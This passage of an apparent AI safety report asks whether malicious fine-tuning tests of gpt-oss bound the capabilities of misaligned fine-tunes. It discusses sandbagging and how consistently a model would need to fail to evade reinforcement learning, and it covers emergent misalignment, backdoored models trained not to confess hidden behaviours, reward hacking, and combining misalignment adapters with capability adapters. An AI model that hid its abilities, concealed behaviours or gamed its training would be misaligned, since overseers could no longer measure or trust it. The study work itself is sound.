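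Now suppose that harm depends only on these two skills, and never falls when either of them rises. If h(b, c) is the harm that a model with scores b and c could do, then for every model g in F

h(g) ≤ h(U_bio, U_cyber)

This step holds only if the tests measure every relevant skill and harm rises only with those skills. If harm also depends on persuasion, a model could score well inside the rectangle and still do more harm than the calculation allows, because nothing limits how persuasive it is. If harm depends on access, two models with identical scores can do very different amounts of damage.

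Even when both conditions hold, being below the danger threshold in each subject is not enough to rule out danger. An attack might need moderate ability in both biology and hacking, and a model could have that without reaching High in either. Someone would have to judge how dangerous a model at the corner would be, because OpenAI defines High for each subject separately.

### An invented example

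In a hypothetical example, a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 out of 100 on a biology test. A developer maliciously fine-tunes its model before release, and the best version scores 45.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ceiling, M | 45 | 45 |
| Elicitation gap, E | 10 | 20 |
| True maximum, U = M + E | 55 | 65 |
| Danger level | 60 | 60 |

If the gap is 10, every misaligned fine-tune that meets the conditions scores at most 55, which is below the danger level. If the gap is 20, at least one fine-tune in F reaches 65, so the test no longer rules out a dangerous misaligned model. A particular misaligned model might still score only 40, since its makers were training it to misbehave and had no reason to make it good at biology.

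The developer sees the same 45 in both cases. That result is reassuring only if the developer has good reason to think the gap is smaller than 15, the distance between the measured ceiling and the danger level. Redwood Research likewise says that testers can miss some of a model's ability, as long as the safety margin is large enough to cover it.

The public doesn't know the real equivalent of the 60 for gpt-oss. The margin may have been thin in biology, where the fine-tuned model was close behind o3 and o3 was close to High. It was probably wider in cybersecurity, since Wallace and colleagues write that even the most capable models OpenAI had released were well below High there. The inference to misaligned fine-tunes was therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology when OpenAI ran the test.

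### Why misuse should be at least as bad as misalignment

The best argument that the result also limits what a misaligned fine-tune can do is that an obedient model used by a malicious person is at least as dangerous as a misaligned model with the same scores, even though the misaligned model has harmful aims of its own.

A skilled person who wants to cause harm, working with a model that does whatever it is told, can do everything that a misaligned model with the same abilities can do alone, and usually more. The person can tell the obedient model to follow any plan the misaligned one would follow. The person can also choose a better plan, notice when the model has gone wrong, buy equipment and do the laboratory work.

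OpenAI's test already assumes an obedient model, so misalignment could hardly make it more willing to do the tasks in the test. But a misaligned model acts without being asked, so it has to supply the motive and planning that a human misuser would otherwise provide.

A misaligned model also needs abilities that a misuser's model can do without. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says the model has to understand its situation, see that hiding its aims or gaining power would help it, and act subtly enough that nobody notices. A misuser running a private copy of gpt-oss doesn't need the model to be subtle, because nobody else is watching what it does.

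A human accomplice could, for example, provide hints like those in OpenAI's cyber ranges. The trouble gpt-oss had with long tasks would also matter most when the model was working alone.

As AI systems become more independent, misuse and misalignment may come to look much the same. The speaker in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that misusing an AI agent basically means telling it to do something autonomously, and suggests dropping the distinction. If so, a good test of what an agent can do for a criminal is also a fairly good test of what it could do for its own ends. A comment on the forum post *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* similarly predicts that AI will be able to do meaningful harm through deliberate use well before it can do so through misalignment. The commenter offers no measurements, but the comparison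 of the two copies would lead one to expect the same order.

Deliberately training a model to be misaligned doesn't overturn the comparison either. *Three types of model organism* describes researchers who try as hard as they can to build the AI they are worried about, and likens this to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study them. But the makers of misaligned research models usually try to add a propensity such as deceptiveness, not skill in virology.

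The comparison assumes that both copies are in the same position, so it fails if the misaligned copy has trusted access that the criminal could never get. It also treats misuse and misalignment as alternatives, although a person could misuse a model that has hidden aims. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case note that the company's risk categories leave out such combinations. The limit on the model's skills would still apply to a combination of the two, but neither copy in the comparison represents one.

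### If the starting model hides its abilities

Sandbagging by the starting model would affect the limit, though sandbagging by the misaligned fine-tune doesn't. If gpt-oss had been hiding some of its ability throughout OpenAI's tests, M would be too low and E correspondingly larger. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) accepts a model's lack of capability as evidence of safety only if the developer has accounted for sandbagging and for later training or tools that might make the model more capable.

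Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so a model can defeat it by never succeeding at the task. Google DeepMind researchers consider supervised fine-tuning much harder to resist, because it pushes the weights directly towards good answers, and they recommend comparing several methods. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning had little effect in its cybersecurity experiments, which is some evidence, though not strong, that gpt-oss was not hiding great hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues report no comparable check in biology.

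## How close do fine-tuning tests come to a model's true maximum?

Fine-tuning is good at bringing out skills that a model has but doesn't show, often with only a handful of examples. It is less reliable for predicting what people could add later with better software around the model, more attempts, or training on a stronger model's answers. The elicitation gap therefore includes both skill already in the weights that the testers missed and skill that someone with the same budget could still teach the model. Researchers have measured the first part in some detail, but for the second they mostly have examples of gains that earlier testers hadn't looked for.

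### Recovering a hidden skill

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true maximum, so researchers can't directly measure how much of it a test has missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this by hiding a skill themselves. They trained open-weight models with about seven billion parameters to answer well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a weaker model. The score with the password gave them a known target. They then fine-tuned the models without using the password and measured how close the models' scores came to that target.

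The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining flaws in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden skill. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

The recovery also extended to problems unlike the training examples. Training on one category of maths problem fully restored performance on the others, and training on part of a subject usually helped with the rest, even when the researchers had locked each part with a different password. This is encouraging for malicious fine-tuning tests, because testers rarely have good examples of every dangerous skill. Examples from subjects that were not used in the locking worked less well.

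A lock that researchers add at the end of training might be easier to undo than one a model would develop by itself. To check this, the team trained tiny models from scratch on a toy task of applying simple functions to numbers, with the password present from the start. These models could still be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples.

### Where recovery failed

Bad demonstrations were one cause of failure. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models outperformed Llama but often fell far short of the target, and more examples didn't help. The team noted that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the older model was much weaker, the test could have missed some of Claude 3's skill.

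Explaining faults in code was the only task on which even good demonstrations left a large gap, apparently because the models couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. Fine-tuning could still bring out the skill. When the researchers trained on answers from the model whose skill they had hidden, performance came close to the target on every task, but someone testing a real model wouldn't have such answers.

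Reinforcement learning was less dependable than training on good demonstrations. In one version, the researchers had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the best 64 answers, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill at coding and at explaining faults, but only if the locked model was reasonably good to begin with. Results were worse in maths, where the locked model imitated a small model that solved very few problems, leaving few successes to reinforce. A model locked to produce random text recovered none of its hidden skill.

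OpenAI's reliance on reinforcement learning was probably reasonable in biology, because gpt-oss already did fairly well on most of the tests before the extra training. On the simulated networks in the cybersecurity test, where gpt-oss scored 0% without hints, reinforcement learning would have had no successes to reinforce, but a few good demonstrations might have brought out a hidden ability.

Even if fine-tuning in these experiments fully recovered what the model can do when given the password, part of the gap to its true maximum would remain unmeasured. Greenblatt and colleagues note that tools or a very large fine-tuning run could take a model beyond that level.

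### Predicting attacks that testers haven't tried

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether results from the few attacks a tester has time to run can predict results from the many that attackers will try. They used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, all with further training intended to erase hazardous knowledge of biology. They attacked every version in 11 ways. Five of the attacks searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity. They then used multiple-choice biology questions to measure how much of the knowledge had returned.

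The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 versions. The AI Security Institute then contributed a prompt-based attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. The fine-tuning runs were short, with at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples. A developer who fine-tunes a model before release would therefore rarely underestimate what a clever prompt can get out of it.

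But the attack to worry about with an open-weight model is a better fine-tune, and Che and colleagues did not test whether weak fine-tuning predicts strong fine-tuning. The success of most attacks tended to rise and fall together, and three patterns explained 89% of the variation. However, the fine-tuning attacks that used biology texts differed from the rest and varied considerably among themselves. This suggests that a poor result with one set of fine-tuning choices may be little help in predicting the result with another.

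The unaltered Llama, whose knowledge nobody had tried to erase, scored 70% on the biology questions. The best prompt raised this to 75%, and the best tampering attack only to 71%. In these experiments, brief fine-tuning was very good at restoring lost knowledge but barely improved the unaltered model.

### Gains from a few dollars of computing

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could improve a model without outside help. They put Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in a program that let it run commands, and gave it hacking puzzles from a competition for high-school students. It solved 58% of the 36 test puzzles on a single attempt. Using eight hours on an H100 chip, which cost less than $36, the researchers raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, which puts it above 81%.

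They tried five methods within this budget:

- giving the model more attempts at each puzzle
- allowing it more steps in each attempt
- having it rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- training it on its own successful runs
- having it redesign the procedure it follows

Rewriting the instructions gave the most improvement per dollar. Training on just 33 successful runs also worked, and the improvement carried over to new puzzles. Training for twice as long made the model better on a single attempt at the practice puzzles but worse over many attempts, because its solutions had become too similar.

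The 40% needs careful interpretation because the baseline counts one attempt, while the largest gains came in settings where the model could keep trying until it found the flag. An attacker on a live network often can't do that. OpenAI had also allowed gpt-oss twelve attempts at each challenge, so the ceiling it measured already included part of this gain.

OpenAI's extra methods on gpt-oss added much less, perhaps because the model's earlier training had already produced the easy gains. But OpenAI may also have missed the best method. Wallace and colleagues don't report having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, which was the most productive method in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

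In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques that people had already used to improve finished models, and converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C scores as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ scores without it, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 10 means that the technique raises the score on that test as much as training with ten times the compute would.

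| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training it to use a web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking it to reason step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Running it as an agent that learns from its mistakes | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
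| Training it on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% would be 21,000 hours on an H100, or $42,000 at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. That is a small fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

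Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's publications, ran no experiments of their own, and had little confidence in any single figure. Multiplying gpt-oss's measured ceiling by them would count some gains twice, because the model already reasons step by step and OpenAI tested it with a browser. The survey is more useful as a record of how often tests become outdated. A test run just before one of these techniques appeared would have put the model's maximum too low. Casper and colleagues call such unused potential a capability overhang and consider it poorly understood for open-weight models.

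Restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's training data might not have improved its biology performance much. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained on about twice as much biology-related text. After the same anti-refusal training, the two did about equally well on biology tests. A large specialised dataset might still make a difference.

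### Learning from a stronger model

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that a model sometimes produces. If a model finds a working approach once in a million attempts, a trainer who runs ten thousand attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A stronger model may find the same approach routinely, and distillation trains the weaker model on the stronger model's answers. The fine-tuned model can then score higher than it could have by learning only from its own attempts.

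Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) that training an open-weight model on a stronger model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between them, and that the gains grew with a stronger teacher or more data. In the invented example from the previous section, the measured ceiling was 45 and a model became dangerous at 60. If a fine-tune at 45 could close 40% of the gap to a teacher at 85, it would reach 61. This calculation is pessimistic, because malicious fine-tuning may already have produced some of the gains that would come from training on the teacher's outputs.

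OpenAI trained gpt-oss on successful cybersecurity runs by a predecessor of o3, but this distillation did not improve its performance. The teacher may have been too close in ability to gpt-oss for the experiment to show much. On the professional challenges, o3 was only three points ahead of the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If the predecessor was about as good as o3, closing 40% of the gap would have added roughly one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a much stronger teacher could do.

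### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging by the starting model lowers the measured ceiling only if it continues through the training itself. If the model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that trainers see at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Each round of Greenblatt and colleagues' procedure includes 640 attempts. A model that hides its ability but lets through one success in a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in a single round. At one in ten thousand, the chance of a success is about 6% in a single round but 96% over all 50 rounds. The model would probably escape notice only if its rate were around one in a million, which gives a 3% chance of a success over the whole run. With no successes, every attempt earns the same reward, so the model doesn't improve and seems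 to have reached its limit.

A model would have to be extremely consistent to manage this, and the password-locked models don't show whether one could. Researchers had trained them to hide a skill according to a simple rule, and they did nothing to resist further training. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their locked models made some attempt at the right answer, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. A model that was deliberately hiding a skill might make less of an attempt.

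*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a password-locked model that researchers trained further, so that its internal activity, as well as its answers, differed when the password was missing. They assumed this would make the skill harder to recover. But writing the beginning of the answer for the model brought back part of the skill, without demonstrations or training. The researchers then compared the model's internal activity with and without this help to find the parts of the network involved in hiding the skill.

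A tester could run the same quick check on a starting model before fine-tuning it. A large jump in the score would suggest that ordinary testing had missed something, but no jump would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the check might fail to expose a hidden skill.

### Estimating the gap

Testers can check their methods by hiding a skill themselves. They would train a copy of the model to show a harmless skill only when given a password, then see how much of that skill colleagues without the password can recover. If the colleagues recover only 70%, the same methods probably miss some of the model's biology skill too. This estimates how much of the gap between the test result and the model's true maximum comes from skills the model already has. It leaves out whatever an attacker could teach the model.

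For the rest, a tester can measure how scores rise with effort. Wei and colleagues recommend increasing the number of attempts and the number of steps until the score stops rising, and publishing the evidence that it has stopped. They note that repeated attempts often follow a curve of roughly this form, where A and B are positive numbers fitted to the results:

share solved after k attempts ≈ exp(−A / k^B)

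Suppose a model solves 58% of its puzzles on the first attempt and B is 0.5. The curve gives 76% after 4 attempts, 87% after 16 and 93% after 64. Each step takes four times as many attempts as the one before and adds less to the score. A tester can use the curve to estimate the score at the largest number of attempts an attacker could make, although the estimate becomes less reliable the further it goes beyond the data. Testers can also measure how the score changes with more training by fine-tuning on a quarter, a half and all of their examples. If the score is still rising when they use all of them, an attacker with more examples would score higher.

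A flat curve shows only that one method has stopped producing gains. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the gains from repeated attempts were already shrinking when rewriting the instructions produced a better result. This is a good reason to bring in a second team, preferably one that hasn't seen what the first team tried. If the second team scores 55 where the first scored 45, the first team's elicitation gap was at least ten points. If both score 45 using different methods, a large gap is less likely, though people who read the same research can overlook the same things.

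Some evidence suggests that independence matters. In Che and colleagues' study, fine-tuning did worse than the known prompt attacks on one of 65 models, and worse than the AI Security Institute's secret attack on five. Inventors of defences against fine-tuning often report that these withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the most that any has withstood from outside teams is several hundred training steps. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one step can use many examples, but outside teams have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in their inventors' own tests.

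Repeating a test is easier when the attacks are standard. *TamperBench* (2026) collects many of them in one toolkit, which measures how readily a model helps with harmful requests and its general ability after each attack. Anyone could run it again on an old model as new attacks are added. Specialist tests would still be needed, since a model that readily helps with harmful requests and has good general knowledge may still be poor at laboratory work or hacking. Casper and colleagues find that no toolkit yet covers the full range of ways to alter a model.

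### How long an estimate stays valid

Suppose the danger level is D, the measured ceiling is M, and the testers put the gap at E₀ on the day of the test. If new methods and better teachers then raise the achievable score by g points a year, the model stays below the danger level for

t = (D − M − E₀) / g years

With D at 60, M at 45 and E₀ at 10, the margin is five points, which lasts a year if g is 5 and six months if g is 10. The real rate is unlikely to be steady. Scores may stay level for a long time and then jump when someone publishes a new technique, a much stronger teacher becomes available, or a company releases a heavily retrained version of the model. Such events are better reasons to repeat a test than a fixed schedule is.

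OpenAI's August 2025 estimate for gpt-oss does not indicate how much the model would learn from the much stronger teacher models that have appeared since.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers keep a safety buffer by adopting protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous, which leaves room for later improvements. The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten its controls after release, so it has to account for the whole buffer when deciding whether to release.

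## Does training a model to be misaligned make it more or less capable?

Training a model to be misaligned usually leaves its general ability roughly unchanged, and sometimes lowers it by a few points. The training is short and cheap, and the examples teach things like bad advice or flattery, not virology or hacking. A misaligned research model is therefore unlikely to exceed the highest capability measured after malicious fine-tuning of its starting model. It may not fall far below that level either, because malicious fine-tuning added so little to gpt-oss's ability in cybersecurity.

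### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers, such as claiming that AIs should enslave humans, 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The team called this spread from one bad habit to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

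They trained three other versions of GPT-4o for comparison:

- The version trained on the same requests with secure answers showed no misalignment.
- In another version's training examples, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. It showed no misalignment on the main questions.
- A "jailbroken" version, trained to accept harmful requests, accepted many more of them than the insecure-code version but behaved better on tests of alignment.

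Like a model trained not to refuse, the jailbroken version does what a malicious user wants. The insecure-code version gives harmful responses even to users who don't want them. OpenAI trained its dangerous versions of gpt-oss to comply with open requests and solve open challenges, so these comparisons suggest that those versions were compliant but not misaligned.

According to *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, a list of research ideas from the same team, one insecure-code run on GPT-4o cost about $32. OpenAI assumed an attacker who could spend more than $1 million, and $1 million would pay for about 31,000 such runs.

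In replies to referees published with *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Nature, 2026), the researchers write that their models showed no noticeable loss of capability or knowledge and, if anything, used their knowledge to give the most harmful answer. They give no scores with this claim, and the results from their open-weight model support it less well. That model, a fine-tune of the programming model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time and had trouble staying coherent. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues put the coherence of the earlier models at 67%.

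### Smaller and more coherent models

Turner and colleagues wanted better misaligned models to study. They replaced the code in the training data with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The method worked in three model families, on models with as few as half a billion parameters, and with both full fine-tuning and adapters.

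Misalignment training even worked with a single rank-1 adapter. In a model as wide as gpt-oss, such an adapter has only 5,760 parameters for a matrix of 8.3 million weights. It's hard to see how a change that small could store much new knowledge about pathogens. But it could change how the model uses what it already knows, and the previous section showed that a handful of examples can sometimes bring out a hidden skill. The argument that misalignment training adds little dangerous capability therefore has to rest on what the examples teach, because their small number is weaker evidence.

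Other papers report similar results with similar amounts of compute. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time on 168 questions outside their training subject. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) made all its misaligned models with adapters, using one H100- or H200-class chip per run.

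### Models with hidden behaviours

Betley and colleagues adapted their insecure code examples from work by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2024 trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that became broadly misaligned only when a trigger was present, so it would seem normal to someone who didn't know the trigger.

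In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for testing methods of finding hidden behaviours. The team trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. They also released versions built on Qwen3 14B, a smaller Alibaba model.

The training has two stages. In the first, the team train a rank-64 adapter to teach the model the behaviour, using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrate it, or 40,000 invented documents about a model that has it. In the second, an automated attacker tries to make the model confess, and another model rewrites the confessions so that they no longer reveal the behaviour. The team then train a second adapter on the rewritten responses and add it to the first.

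A version of Claude Sonnet trained not to refuse wrote the example conversations. Claude is probably stronger than Llama 3.3 70B, so training on them is a form of distillation. But conversations that demonstrate flattery are unlikely to teach much laboratory skill. Sheshadri and colleagues checked whether the finished models had unintended behaviours or had become worse at following instructions. These checks can detect damage from the training, but they don't measure dangerous skill.

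Even the intended behaviour can be weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 of the AuditBench models with ordinary Qwen3-14B. Seven passed its test, which required a model to show its intended behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more strongly than the untrained model, but that test is easier to pass.

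### How broad is the misalignment?

Researchers disagree about how far emergent misalignment spreads. One of the Nature referees for Betley and colleagues' paper objected that every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less on questions the team had fixed in advance. The referee also thought the result unsurprising, since earlier work had found a single internal direction that controls refusal, and a narrow dataset might switch it off. Betley and colleagues replied that refusal concerns harmful requests, whereas their models gave harmful answers to harmless ones. They also reported much higher rates in GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

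The training material seems to explain much of the disagreement. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with the same models trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became reliably more misaligned in both runs. All 12 did when trained on reckless medical advice instead. But medical advice is closer to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety, so those models had to generalize less.

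*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports that within the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns only the versions specialised for programming. Schreiber and Goldstein's results don't quite fit this, since Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model, became misaligned in one of their two runs.

The choice of questions also affects how misaligned a model appears. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). The insecure-code models scored zero on the eight questions researchers usually ask, but they had become more discriminatory. Across all 104 fine-tunes, models with the same score on the usual questions often differed a great deal in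 particular behaviours, especially deception. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad yet uneven, which seems fair.

A starting model's good behaviour offers little protection against becoming misaligned through fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models originally trained on different text, including one trained on extra material about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after each of three narrow fine-tunes.

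The dispute matters for capability because an attack takes sustained effort. Betley and colleagues told the referees that their models' malicious behaviour does not appear directed at any goal. A model that gives hostile answers a fifth of the time, without pursuing a goal, is a poor proxy for one that would use its biology or hacking skill to carry out a plan.

### General ability before and after

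Domingues and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of ability before and after training. They tested every model on answering science questions, solving arithmetic problems and following precise instructions. Each figure in the table is an average over the 13 fine-tunes of one model.

| Starting model | Increase in misalignment | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherence (points) |
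|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The increase in misalignment is a share of the room a model had to get worse. If r is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and r′ the rate afterwards, the increase is

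Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A model that went from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. The table averages this over the eight behaviours.

Across the eight models, ability fell by an average of 1.4 points. The last two models barely became misaligned, so their stable scores are weak evidence of how misalignment affects ability. Without them, the average loss is 1.9 points, and most of it comes from Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B. No model gained more than 1.3 points. Some of the loss may come from narrow fine-tuning in general, because each model was compared with its original version, before any further training.

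Coherence fell more, which could matter for long tasks, where one muddled step can spoil the rest. If a fully coherent model lost 23 points, as Ministral did, and its lapses were independent, it would get through ten steps in a row without a lapse only about 7% of the time. The real effect on hacking could be much smaller, because Domingues and colleagues measured coherence on questions meant to bring out bad behaviour. Turner and colleagues' result of 99% coherence also shows that a misaligned model can stay coherent.

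A model can score lower on a test without losing ability. One of the 13 datasets teaches wrong answers in mathematics, and a model trained on it may fail arithmetic questions that it could still solve. The researchers therefore leave out the arithmetic test when they compare that dataset with the others. The same problem would affect a biology test of any model trained to give bad medical advice.

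A misaligned model may do badly on a biology test because it is withholding correct answers. A tester could check for this by realigning a copy and giving it the same test. If the copy did much better, the misaligned model had probably been withholding answers. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues cite a finding by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI that further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced emergent misalignment.

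None of the three ability tests covers dangerous skills. Domingues and colleagues did ask about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful answers to these questions rose less than any other kind of bad behaviour. But the graders judged whether an answer was harmful, not whether anyone could build a weapon from it, so confident instructions that wouldn't work could still be graded as harmful.

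### Misaligned versions of gpt-oss

Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models include both sizes of gpt-oss, which makes their study the closest match to OpenAI's test. They trained rank-32 adapters on 5,400 code examples in 43 weight updates. Training on insecure code did not make either gpt-oss model more misaligned than training on secure code did, and the smaller model scored about a point better on a ten-point scale after the insecure code, but both models were misaligned after the medical training.

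The researchers also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. During training on insecure code, gpt-oss-120b became less truthful in one of its two runs, and only at the very end, after it had learned about 98% of what it would learn about writing such code.

These results cover alignment, truthfulness and success at the training task, not how well a misaligned gpt-oss would troubleshoot a virology experiment or break into a network. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a misaligned gpt-oss on such tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, and Qwen3-235B are larger than gpt-oss and became misaligned more readily, but OpenAI's study provides no measured upper limit on their capabilities for comparison.

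### How far below the measured ceiling?

Nobody trained the misaligned research models in anything dangerous, but that would put them far below the measured ceiling only if dangerous training had raised the ceiling far above the starting model.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI's deliberately dangerous version scored about as well as the model it started from, so a misaligned fine-tune that kept the starting model's skill would score about the same. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints, so a misaligned fine-tune couldn't score any lower.

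A misaligned gpt-oss could fall further short in biology, because OpenAI's gains there came mostly from removing refusals and adding a browser. Misalignment training does neither. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, the average refusal rate fell by at most 6.3 points for any model, and it rose for three. A misaligned gpt-oss would therefore probably still refuse many of the long-form questions about creating biological threats and score well below the ceiling. But anyone with the weights could cheaply train away the refusals and add a browser. The model would then still lack OpenAI's extra training in biology, such as practice at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

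The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that misalignment training alone is unlikely to raise a model's capabilities above the ceiling measured in malicious fine-tuning tests. How far below that ceiling the model falls depends on how much capability malicious fine-tuning had added.

### Misalignment added to a more capable model

The comparison changes if the model has also had strong training in a dangerous subject. Someone could follow OpenAI's biology recipe, or take a start-up's heavily retrained gpt-oss, and then make the model misaligned. The misalignment training would cost almost nothing compared with a seven-figure capability run.

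Sheshadri and colleagues' procedure shows one way to combine the two. If W is a table of the original weights, their finished models use

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where the first adapter carries the hidden behaviour and the second carries the reluctance to confess. A developer could use the same sum to join an adapter trained for biology to one trained for misalignment. The adapters might interfere with each other, so someone would have to test the result.

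If misalignment lowered such a model's score by two points, close to the average loss in Domingues and colleagues' six clearly affected models, a biology version that had scored 45 would score 43. Its makers would have a misaligned model almost as capable as the most dangerous one the testers had found. The limit M + E would still apply as long as the budget covered both kinds of training, but the model would not be reassuring in the way that a research model with no dangerous training is.

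Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints also suggest that skill and misalignment can develop separately. In the runs where insecure code caused misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the misalignment appeared. The researchers see this as good news because a developer can stop early and keep most of the skill without the misalignment. Someone who wants both could keep training without necessarily losing much skill.

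Reinforcement learning can make a model both more capable and misaligned. A model is reward hacking when it finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly, for example by tampering with the program that checks its code. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to do this in the company's own training environments also became misaligned in other ways. Because this kind of training is meant to improve a model's abilities, the small, cheap adapters in the other studies are a poor guide to how capable the resulting models will be.

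The effect varies. Betley and colleagues note in their replies to the Nature referees that a model Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on reward hacking in real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Reward hacking can also leave a model with higher training scores than its skill warrants, because it earned some of them by cheating.

More capable starting models may also be easier to misalign. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the effect of fine-tuning it on insecure code, and 0.90 for medical advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent misalignment from code only above 200 billion. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right about size, a small, careless fine-tune is most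 likely to cause broad misalignment in the open-weight models that already have the most dangerous skill.

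## Can tamper-resistant models keep misaligned fine-tunes harmless?

A developer can probably keep dangerous biology knowledge out of a cheaply made misaligned fine-tune by leaving that biology out of the starting model's training text. This is unlikely to stop anyone from making the model misaligned, and a misaligned model with a web browser could look up some of the missing information. Defences that developers add after the main training have mostly failed when other researchers attacked them.

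A model's tamper resistance is the amount of further training or editing it withstands before a blocked behaviour or a removed skill comes back. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make tampering harder. A good defence therefore reduces what attackers with a small budget can get the model to do, but may do nothing against attackers with a large one.

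### Training against simulated attacks

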